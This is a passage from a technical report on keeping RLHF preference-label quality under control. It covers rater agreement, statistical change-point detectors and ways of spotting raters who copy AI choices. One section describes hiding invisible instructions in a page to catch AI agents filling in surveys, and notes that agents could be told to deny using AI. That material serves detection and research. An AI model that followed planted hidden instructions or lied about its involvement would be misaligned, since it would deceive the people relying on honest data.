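In the third row, the raters still doing their own work have lost five points of accuracy, but agreement is only one point lower than at the start, a drop few developers would investigate.

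Copiers who use different AI systems can still raise agreement, because the systems tend to agree with one another. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of proposed astronomy research questions, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 67 of 90 items the same label, a kappa of 0.60, while a non-expert and a professional labelling team reached a kappa of 0.17. If each copier in the example used a different system, and any two systems agreed on 80% of pairs, overall agreement would rise slightly, to 69%.

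Labels copied from a language model may be hard to distinguish from honest ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. Agreement with the coders, measured by alpha, averaged 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. In those projects, a crowd worker who secretly used a model would probably have agreed with the coders more closely than the other crowd workers did.

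### Better models, lower agreement

Agreement can also fall when the raters have not become less accurate. The raters in the earlier example, who are right on 90% of clear pairs and 65% of close ones, agree on 82% of the clear pairs and 54.5% of the close ones. If the model improves and the share of clear pairs falls from 70% to 40%, overall agreement drops from about 74% to 65.5%.

Published figures fit this pattern. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement between researchers was lowest when both summaries came from the same trained model and highest when a person had written one of them. In the human evaluations for *Llama 2*, three raters scored each comparison on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured with AC2 (a version of AC1 for ordered labels), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the two models won about equally often and higher when one was clearly better.

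*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, reports that reward models also predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. The paper notes that such pairs were rare in the training data too, so the responses' closeness in quality was not the only cause.

A developer who mistakes this for a decline in the raters might tighten the instructions until agreement recovers. A rule such as "if in doubt, choose the shorter response" would raise agreement, but the labels would then reflect the rule more than the raters' judgment.

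### What developers have reported

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports rates of agreement from one of the first projects to train language models with RLHF. When choosing one of four texts, the project's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

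OpenAI worked more closely with its raters on the summarisation project, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%. Across the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

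Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't select them by the quality of their labels. Its researchers agreed with the raters on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, but suspect that these comparisons were a poor sample.

Newer figures for expert raters are hardly higher. The 71.4% agreement on pairs of research reports dates from 2026. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts agreed 71% of the time even though each comparison took them over an hour on average, so lack of time can't be the main reason that careful people disagree.

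The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on those labels, but the real limit is probably higher. A model that always chose the more popular response could match about 71% of individual labels if the disagreement is concentrated in evenly divided pairs, and about 83% if it is spread across all pairs. It could match the majority of three experts even more often. A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the raters' agreement rate without anything being wrong with the test.

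Some published coefficients are much higher because the developer calculated them after removing disagreement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia collected three to five labels for most pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no overall winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a larger dataset, again after keeping the three most similar labels.

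Such filtering may give cleaner training data, but it makes the coefficient useless for monitoring. If five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three must choose the same one, so the three most similar labels always agree perfectly. Nvidia's six-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, but the filtering still inflates the coefficient.

Allowing ties also changes measured agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters reached an alpha of 0.47 on 120 pairs of answers, after the researchers had excluded a sixth for agreeing less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater saw a tie and the other a winner. When both raters picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and an outside group gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. Adding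 or removing a "same" button is therefore likely to change agreement sharply, even if nothing else changes.

### How much disagreement is reasonable?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted preferences as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides considered their preferred response significantly better in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

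The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several sensible readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
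| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. Two attentive people could easily disagree about which response is better without either making a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses, which can't fully separate the two. A tired rater who picks the longer answer without reading it would also produce a disagreement that looks like a preference for length. The low share of errors in the table therefore doesn't estimate how often raters were careless.

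Still, the results make it hard to defend a fixed target such as 80% agreement. Experts rating the research reports had a kappa of 0.503 (about 75% raw agreement) on law and regulation, but 0.348 (about 67%) on the arts. Adding more arts questions would therefore lower the average even if the experts rated the same way as before.

Removing the raters who disagree most may not improve the feedback. In its summarisation project, OpenAI tried leaving out workers with poorer agreement and found that this did not help the reward model. A rater who disagrees with the others may even be the only one whose judgement hasn't drifted.

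### Reporting agreement so that a decline shows

If a developer reports agreement separately for clear and close pairs, a change in the mix of pairs no longer looks like a change in the raters. In the earlier example, agreement stays at 82% for clear pairs and 54.5% for close pairs while overall agreement falls by eight points.

The difficulty groups need to come from something other than the current raters' labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five labels for each item and grouped items by how many raters agreed. About a quarter of the items were unanimous. An AI judge matched the winning label more often in the groups with more agreement, which suggests that disagreement is a fair measure of difficulty when the raters are stable. But grouping items this way can hide a decline in the raters themselves. If they become careless, they disagree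 on pairs that used to be clear, those pairs move into the difficult group, and agreement within each group barely changes.

A developer could instead use the difference between the scores that an old, frozen reward model gives the two responses, or record which two models wrote them. Earlier raters' labels for the same pairs would also work if they used the same format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had students both score responses and compare them, the pairs the students disagreed on were mostly different in the two formats.

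A fixed reference set removes changes in difficulty, but agreement on it still won't reveal drift that all the raters share. To watch for drift, OpenAI used a cheaper variant in its summarisation project. Most batches included comparisons between summaries by an early model and reference summaries by people, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred one kind to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. Raters can't come to recognise new examples as they can repeated pairs, but this check detects only drift that affects the choice between those two kinds of summary.

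Agreement should also be calculated separately for each batch, because a cumulative figure reacts slowly. After nine equal batches at 70% agreement and one at 60%, the cumulative figure is still 69%. Abdulmumin and colleagues' pooled kappa for the Setswana tweets hid a decline in this way. If several vendors supply labels, agreement should be calculated for each vendor too. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one vendor made strong choices more often, while those from another hedged, possibly because the vendors had trained them differently, although the prompts also differed.

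An average over all raters can hide a small group who agree with one another far too often. In the example where 30% copy and the others slip, average agreement is 67%, but it is 100% between two copiers, 65% between a copier and an honest rater, and 62.5% between two honest raters. A table of agreement for each pair of raters would show this if each pair had judged enough of the same comparisons. Two independent raters who agree 62.5% of the time would match on 20 out of 20 comparisons about once in 12,000 tries. Close comparisons are better for this test, because good raters often match on a long run of clear ones. A suspicious match could also mean that two colleagues have been discussing their answers.

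## Change-point detection

Known-answer items, repeated items and agreement figures produce new results every day or week, and some will be bad by chance. *Change-point detection* is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether a run of bad results means the process behind them has changed. The *change point* is when the change happens, and the *detection delay* is the number of observations between the change and the alarm.

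### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run once on an unchanged rater, gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If a developer runs it on fresh data every week for six months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74% (1 − 0.95²⁶). Using all the data collected so far helps, but testing after each of ten equal batches still gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. A developer who never stopped testing this way would eventually be certain to get one.

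Sequential methods allow some false alarms but limit how often they occur. The *average run length* is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A stricter rule makes false alarms rarer, but it also increases the delay in detecting a real change. *Beyond boundaries*, a 2024 survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first worst-case theory of this trade-off, in 1971. Lorden fixed a minimum average run length and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay.

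How much a detection delay matters depends on how fast the observations arrive. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example with a delay of 60 samples, which is two months if samples are daily and one second if a sensor takes 60 samples a second. Known-answer items arrive at a rate closer to the daily one.

### CUSUM on known-answer items

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a rater has got worse. After each known-answer item, the new total is

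S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable the rater's answer would be after the decline than before it. The alarm goes off when S reaches the threshold h.

Suppose a rater normally gets 10% of known-answer items wrong, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. An error is twice as likely after the decline, so it adds ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.693 to the running total. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so it changes the total by ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.118.

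| Item | Answer | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.118 | 0 (the total can't go below zero) |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.693 | 1.151 |

If the running sum had no floor at zero, a year of good work would push it far down, and a later decline in the rater's work would have to reverse that drop before triggering an alarm.

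With 10% errors, the total falls by 0.037 per item on average and so stays near zero. With 20% errors, it rises by 0.0444 per item on average. A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ items between false alarms, so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees at least 1,000. For high thresholds, *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) gives the expected delay as roughly the threshold divided by the average rise. With these numbers, the delay is 6.9 / 0.0444, or about 155 items.

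If known-answer items make up 5% of the rater's work, 155 items correspond to about 3,100 labels, or three weeks at 1,000 labels a week. If 50 raters decline together and the developer feeds all their answers into one CUSUM, it raises an alarm after about three known-answer items from each rater. That corresponds to about 62 labels per rater, which is less than a day's work.

Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the guaranteed interval between false alarms by 2.7 but adds only about 23 items to the delay. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) explains that CUSUM is the best possible rule in Lorden's sense when the developer knows both error rates in advance.

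The guarantee is very conservative, however. For this example, a fuller calculation gives an average of about 37,000 items between false alarms and a detection delay of about 140 items. A developer who would accept one false alarm per 1,000 items could use a threshold of about 3.4 and detect the decline after about 62 items. The developer can find such a threshold by simulation, but needs an accurate estimate of the rater's normal error rate. If that rate is 12% rather than the assumed 10%, the lower threshold produces a false alarm about every 390 items.

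Some declines happen too quickly for so few checks to detect. One rater in the image-labelling data that Mou and colleagues examined was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. This rater failed four of the ten attention checks, which would add at most 2.8 to the total. That is below both thresholds, so this CUSUM would have raised no alarm before the session ended.

### Other detectors

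| Method | Rule | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Alarm if a batch's result x is outside μ ± 3σ | Large, sudden faults, and checking that the baseline is stable |
| Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) | z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z; alarm if z is outside μ ± 3σ√(λ / (2 − λ)) | Small or gradual shifts in regular batches |
| Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) | Update the probability of every possible time since the last change | Estimating when the change happened |
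| Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) | Drop old data when the older and newer parts of a window differ by more than ε | Long streams of plentiful data with no fixed normal level |
| E-detector | M = L × max(1, previous M); alarm when M reaches A | Controlling false alarms with few assumptions |

In the first two rows, μ is the normal average and σ the standard deviation of a batch's result. Suppose a rater answers 50 known-answer items a week with a normal error rate of 10%. Then σ is 4.2 percentage points and the upper limit of the Shewhart chart is 22.7%, so an alarm requires at least 12 errors in a week. A rater whose error rate hasn't changed makes that many in about one week in 310. If the error rate rises to 20%, the rater makes that many in 29% of weeks, and the chart takes 3.5 weeks on average to raise an alarm. If it rises to 15%, the chart takes 16 weeks on average. The CUSUM with a threshold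 of 6.9 takes about ten weeks to detect the same rise and gives fewer false alarms.

*SPC or On Line QC* (Maghsoodloo) explains that the usual control limits put the chance of a false alarm at about 0.27% per point because stopping a factory for nothing is expensive. That figure assumes the results follow a bell curve. *Plotting basic control charts* (Mohammed, 2008) recommends Shewhart charts for establishing a baseline from past data, and notes that CUSUM and EWMA charts detect smaller shifts.

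An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent batches more weight. With λ = 0.2, the latest week counts for 20% of the average, the week before for 16%, and each earlier week for 80% as much as the week after it. The upper limit for the same rater is 14.2%. If the rater's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the expected average rises from 10% to 12%, 13.6% and then 14.9%, so it crosses the limit in the third week.

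BOCPD calculates how probable it is that the current run of stable behaviour began at each earlier item. Each new answer either continues a run or starts a new one:

- weight of a continued run = old weight × P(answer | run so far) × (1 − H)
- weight of a new run = sum over all old runs of old weight × P(answer | run so far) × H

H is the assumed chance of a change at any item. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a run with a errors in n items, a simple prediction for the chance of another error is (a + 1) / (n + 2). The developer doesn't have to specify how bad the rater might become, and the method gives a range of likely dates for the change. But the result depends on H, which the developer usually has to guess.

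ADWIN needs no fixed baseline. In its simplest form, the difference that makes it drop old data is

ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The older part of the window has n₀ observations, the newer part has n₁, n is their total, and δ sets how readily the method reports a change. With 1,000 old items, 200 new ones and δ = 0.05, the two averages must differ by 18.6 percentage points. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% would go undetected at that stage. Versions that account for the data's variance are more sensitive, but ADWIN is better suited to a figure available for every label, such as how often raters choose the option on the left of the screen.

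*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a framework that controls false alarms without assuming a particular distribution. For known-answer items, a suitable multiplier is L = 1 + λ(x − 0.1), where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With λ = 1.11, an error multiplies M by 2 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.889. The logarithms of these multipliers are 0.693 and −0.118, so this e-detector is the CUSUM from the example in another form.

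In this framework, an alarm at M = 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 items between false alarms, provided only that an unchanged rater's expected error rate, given everything so far, never exceeds 10%. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid because the developer can check the result after every item. The value of x can also be a partial score between 0 and 1.

A developer who doesn't know how large the decline will be can average several e-detectors with different values of λ. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average still controls false alarms. Compared with using only the best of four detectors, averaging all four raises the evidence required by at most ln 4, or 1.39, which is about 31 more items in the example.

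### Harder items and slow drift

A CUSUM with fixed scores will raise a false alarm if known-answer items get harder. To prevent this, the developer can calculate the scores from each item's own error rate, estimated from earlier raters. For example, the scores could be calculated for a decline that multiplies the odds of an error by 2.25, as a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% does.

| Normal error rate on the item | After the decline | An error adds | A correct answer subtracts | Items needed if all are like this |
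|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 0.786 | 0.025 | 633 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.693 | 0.118 | 155 |
| 35% | 54.8% | 0.448 | 0.363 | 85 |

Errors on hard items count for less, and correct answers on them count for more. Hard items also reveal this kind of decline sooner. Easy items are better for detecting a rater who starts guessing on everything, because the error rate on the easiest items jumps from 2% to 50%. A CUSUM designed for that change needs about five of the easiest items to detect it, or about 146 of the hardest. A developer who wants to catch both problems needs both kinds of item, and probably two charts.

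Educational testers also use CUSUM to monitor a test taker's answers for unusual patterns. Wan and Keller explain how to do this in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change. The total in the CUSUM for detecting an increase in error rate from 10% to 20% tends to grow only when the rate is above 14.5%. If the rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over 1,000 items, the first 450 items add little to the total. At a threshold of 6.9, a lasting increase to 15% takes about 500 items to detect, and an increase to 12% takes nearly 4,000, or about a year and a half at 50 items a week.

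The baseline must also stay fixed. If the developer keeps recalculating the normal error rate from the last few weeks, a slow decline becomes part of what counts as normal. A rater whose error rate rises by half a percentage point a week will always look much as they did a month earlier, but after six months they make 13 more errors per 100 items. ADWIN has a similar weakness because it may have dropped the oldest data by then.

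### One rater, a few or the whole team

The pooled CUSUM that detects a shared decline from three items per rater is useless if only one rater in 50 gets worse, because the team's error rate would rise only from 10% to 10.2%. Finding that rater requires a separate chart for each person, and 50 charts produce more false alarms than one. The developer has to raise each chart's threshold by ln 50, from 6.9 to 10.8, to keep an average of at least 1,000 rounds between false alarms across the team, where a round is one item per rater. This increases the delay in detecting a single declining rater from about 155 of that rater's items to about 244.

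Often the change will affect a group, such as ten raters from the same vendor. A team-wide CUSUM designed for the resulting rise from 10% to 12% needs about 66 items from every rater, while a chart for that vendor alone needs about 16 from each of the ten. Charts by vendor, work shift and start date are therefore worth keeping alongside those for individuals and the whole team, with higher thresholds to allow for the extra charts. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring many series at once, including when nobody knows beforehand which will change.

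Pooling works only if raters get different items, or if the developer counts each item once. If 50 raters get the same ambiguous item and half miss it, the pooled total jumps by 14.4 and sets off an alarm immediately.

Raters can drift together without any change in their accuracy on known-answer items. To catch this, the developer can track how often raters choose the warmer response on the close pairs in the fixed reference set, using one CUSUM chart to detect a rise and another to detect a fall. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes about 3,800 independent judgments, which 100 raters making 50 judgments each per week can supply in less than a week. The same methods can track agreement between raters, as long as the mix of clear and close pairs stays constant.

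### Alarms that arrive after training

If 5% of a rater's items have known answers, the rater will have added about 3,100 labels between the decline and the alarm. A developer who trains the reward model on each week's batch as it arrives will already have used most of them. Raising the share of known-answer items to 10% halves the number of affected labels but takes another 5% of the rater's time. The developer could also hold back labels for three weeks, but by then they are less useful because they rate an older model's responses.

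CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is the last time the total was at zero. If the total was last at zero at item 400 and the alarm came at item 560, the rater's labels after item 400 are the most suspect. The estimate can be wrong by many items, so it helps to collect more data around that point.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tests its software for slowdowns every few hours. After a suspicious result, its system goes back and tests the versions between tests, several times each, to find the one responsible. A preference-data team could similarly ask reliable raters to rejudge stored pairs from several dates around the suspected change.

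Exam boards sometimes correct a consistently severe marker by adding marks to all the work they graded. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) says this correction is untenable if the marker's behaviour changed partway through. *Quality control of examination marking* (Bell, Bramley and colleagues, 2007) says it is also hard to justify when a marker is severe because they reject certain correct answers. The board must then have the answers marked again, unless it caught the problem early.

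### Control charts for exam markers

The published applications closest to RLHF come from exam marking. Omar (2010), in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, introduced Shewhart charts for the average and spread of markers' scores, and illustrated them with real and simulated ratings. According to Omar, researchers in educational measurement had previously tried only CUSUM charts. Charting the spread is useful because a marker who stops using the top and bottom of the scale can still have a normal average.

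A Maryland state testing programme began using Shewhart charts in 2001. *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, 2011) reports that the work cost under $20,000. Each year's markers rescored a sample of the previous year's papers, and the charts tracked how the two groups of markers differed in average score, spread and other statistics. An expert panel looked only at results outside the charts' limits. The paper's five examples concern test scores and reliability, so they don't show how well the charts detected changes in the markers.

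These charts also had a short baseline, because the earliest data were from 1996. If the limits are based on only five earlier values, a normal new value falls outside them about 5% of the time instead of 0.27%. The programme compared markers on 11 kinds of statistic in 18 combinations of grade and subject, which makes 198 charts. A 5% rate would produce about ten false flags a year across these charts, compared with about one every two years with a well-established baseline.

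Adding alarm rules also makes false alarms more frequent. Schafer and colleagues list several such rules, including seven consecutive points on the same side of the baseline. In an unchanged process, that rule alone gives a false alarm about every 127 points, compared with about every 370 for the standard limits.

Bell and colleagues, at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, looked for a method simple enough to run during marking. They simulated 3,200 candidates and a group of markers whose severity they set in advance. Comparing averages ranked the markers by severity almost as accurately as a more complex Rasch model, the kind Uto extended to study drift, and also identified markers who were severe on only one question. This is encouraging for developers who want a simple check, but the simulation assigned answers to markers at random, and the researchers did not report false-alarm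 rates or detection delays.

Comparing markers with their group average can mislead when the whole group moves. Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of essay markers in five successive periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. A chart of each marker's distance from the average would show this as an improvement, whether or not the average was right. They also planned to test whether feedback affected drift, but the comparison failed, apparently because the team leaders who passed on the feedback influenced both conditions.

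Rescoring old work provides a more stable reference. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that tests based on rescored responses had good power to detect drift and gave slightly fewer false alarms than intended. The tests worked only when the analysis accounted for how the rescoring was designed; an ordinary trend analysis was not effective. A developer that relabels old pairs because they looked doubtful would need a similar adjustment.

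Researchers have extended this kind of monitoring to other tasks. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposes methods for tracking people and software that score the same kinds of essay. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (2018) uses charts to track the scoring of speech. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) examines whether markers of a 2002 English literature exam changed in accuracy or in how they used the scale.

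### Detectors and human judges on real series

The delays calculated above assume one clean change from a known level, which real data seldom provide. Benchmarks instead use real series in which people have marked the changes, and score each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changes that are real) and recall (the share of real changes that the method reports).

In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2022) tested methods on 37 series about subjects such as oil prices and road safety laws, each marked by five people. With default settings, no method did significantly better than a rule that never reports a change. On series with a single variable, BOCPD scored 0.66 by default and 0.89 with the best settings for each series, which nobody could know in advance. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for software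 speed in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*. Across 12 methods and 1,154 series, the average F1 rose from 0.70 with default settings to 0.90 with the best ones.

Besbes and colleagues tested more of the detectors that work on data as it arrives. Eleven Mozilla engineers marked changes in 174 series.

| Method | F1, default settings | F1, best single setting |
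|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's own test | 0.71 | not tuned |
| BOCPD | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Never report a change | 0.41 | not applicable |
| EWMA | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Shewhart | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| CUSUM | 0.22 | 0.31 |

CUSUM's low score is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a detection only if it was within five observations of a marked change. A correct alarm raised 20 observations late would count as one false alarm and one miss. The engineers also marked an average of six changes per series, whereas CUSUM is designed to catch one lasting shift. Costa and colleagues cite two studies in which CUSUM reliably found small slowdowns with few false alarms. The benchmark is still a good reason to avoid default settings and not to treat the time of an alarm as the time of the change.

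The best of these methods is a repeated ordinary t-test. Mozilla makes it usable by requiring a change of at least 2% and a t-value above 7, whereas a value of about 2 would be significant in a single test. Even so, at least 12.5% of the company's 3,912 groups of alerts in one year were false, and one false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate. The strict threshold also makes the test miss real changes, and its recall in the benchmark was only 58%.

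People disagree about changes too. Of the 5,781 changes that the Mozilla engineers marked, 24% were supported by everyone who saw the series and 22% by nobody else. In the study by Costa and colleagues, five experts marked 5,815 distinct changes between them, but all five agreed on only 618. They disagreed more on series they found difficult. Van den Burg and Williams also hid simulated series with known changes among the real ones. All five people found the change in two of these, but two of the five saw no change in a series with regular cycles. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on one analyst to decide from a chart whether raters have changed.

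Combining change-point methods can help once all the data have been collected. Besbes and colleagues ran four methods that analyse a whole series at once and accepted a change only if at least three of them found it. This raised F1 to 0.78, higher than any of the methods alone. Combining methods that analyse data as they arrive did not help, and the best score was 0.49. Combining whole-series methods could therefore be useful for dating a past change in raters, but not for raising a prompt alarm.

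### No published test on RLHF data

No published study appears to have tested any of these detectors on preference labels collected for RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose labels change over time, but doesn't specify a sequential test. The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose has not filled this gap either. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues note that existing quality checks are hard to apply to preference data because it lacks true labels.

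The 155-item delay is therefore calculated, not measured on real raters. A company could measure the delay using its own records of known-answer items. It would select periods when raters seemed stable, change some of the raters' correct answers to errors from a randomly chosen date onward, and run the detector on the altered records. Running the same detector on the unaltered records would show how often it raises false alarms.

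## Detecting choices copied from an AI

Software that detects AI-written text can't identify a copied choice between A and B, because the choice has no writing style. An AI system's choices may also be statistically hard to distinguish from people's. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) used agreement between raters to test whether a language model could blend into a group of people. The model blended in on film ratings (p = 0.004). The test could not establish that it blended in on judgments of political claims (p = 0.155), but this does not show that it stood out.

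### Written reasons and activity on the page

Some tasks also ask raters to explain their choices, which gives a detector text to check. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) identifies two error rates that matter, the share of AI-written text a detector misses and the share of human text it wrongly flags. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?*, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023. If AI had written 200 of 1,000 critiques, that detector would have flagged 52 of them and 72 of the 800 written by people.

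Newer commercial detectors may do much better, but Velutharambath and colleagues note that detectors get considerably worse when someone paraphrases the text, and that text written jointly by a person and an AI system is even harder to classify. Even a perfect detector could not establish who made the choice, because it would identify only who wrote the critique.

Keystrokes are firmer evidence of copying than writing style. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. A rater who retypes a chatbot's critique would pass this check.

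*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared several other signs of AI use in a survey about drones. It classed 46 of the 199 participants as suspected AI users, either because of how they copied and pasted text or because they admitted using AI.

| Trace | 46 suspected AI users | 153 others |
|---|---|---|
| Switched tabs at least once per open question | 24 | 18 |
| Average number of mouse clicks | 71.8 | 69.1 |
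| Median completion time | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |

The counts in the first row follow from the published accuracy and F1 score. Classifying participants by tab switching was correct for 80% of them, but labeling nobody an AI user would have been correct for 77%. The suspected AI users took longer, although the difference was not statistically significant. Many researchers instead treat unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, so some of these differences may reflect the platform.

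Pasting is a much weaker signal when raters only choose between responses. A rater can copy both responses into a chatbot, read its verdict and click, which leaves no trace except the copying, and photographing the screen with a phone avoids even that. Xu and Malkin doubted that people would retype a chatbot's answers, because retyping saves no time, but that reasoning doesn't apply to preference labels, which take only one click. Prolific sells a check for chatbot use that looks for behaviour such as pasting and tab switching, but it covers only free-text questions, according to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*

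Blocking copy and paste may not help much. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, possibly because participants had disabled the script that recorded it. Another 29.4% were of poor quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

### AI agents and hidden instructions

An AI agent that operates the browser itself leaves different traces than a person who consults a chatbot does. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that mouse tracking caught 94% of agents and wrongly flagged 4% of people. A person copying from a chatbot still moves the mouse like a person, so this result is little evidence that mouse tracking can detect copied choices. Typing patterns have a similar limit. In tests of survey platforms by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, typing patterns detected every commercial agent that worked alone, but only 63% of runs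 in which a person assisted the agent Atlas.

Asking whether AI was used can work surprisingly well on agents. In Xu and Malkin's experiments, agents from Anthropic and Perplexity completed the survey 63 times and admitted using AI 61 times. But someone who wanted to cheat could tell the agent to deny it.

One of the more effective tests in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues works on multiple-choice questions. They added an instruction to pick an unlikely answer, in transparent text that people can't see but an agent reads. A developer could similarly hide an instruction to choose the clearly worse response. The instruction might also reach a chatbot when a rater copies the page's text, but a screenshot would leave it out. Screen-reading software could read the hidden text aloud to a blind rater, so the developer would need to check a failed test before acting on it.

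### Comparing raters while holding the AI's answer constant

Copied choices can also leave a pattern across many items. In *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs neither text nor trusted answers. It builds on *peer prediction*, which scores people by how their answers relate to those of others. Ordinary agreement can reward raters who copy the same AI system. The new method therefore looks for agreement that the AI's answers can't explain:

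1. The developer has an AI system judge the same pairs of responses and groups the pairs by its answer.
2. For each pair that a rater judged, the method randomly picks another rater, the peer, who judged it too. The rater gains a point if the two agree.
3. It then picks a different pair from the same group that the peer judged. The rater loses a point if their answer to the original pair matches the peer's answer to this different pair.
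4. It averages the results within each group and weights the groups by size.

Suppose the AI system is right on 75% of the pairs where it chooses A, and raters are 80% accurate with independent errors. Two honest raters agree on the same pair 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Each chooses A for 65% of the pairs where the AI system does (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), so their answers to two different pairs from this group match 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). An honest rater's expected score is 0.68 − 0.545 = 0.135.

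A rater who copies the AI system chooses A every time. An honest peer chooses A 65% of the time, whether on the same pair or a different one, so the copier scores 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. Two copiers always agree, on the same pair and on different pairs, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Random guessing also scores zero. A low score therefore suggests that a rater contributed little judgment of their own, but doesn't show that they used AI.

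With the error rates used earlier for known-answer items, telling a score of 0.135 from zero takes about 150 pairs that the rater shares with honest peers. The number rises as the AI system improves. If its answer is right for a share π of the group and raters have accuracy a, an honest rater scores

2π(1 − π)(2a − 1)²

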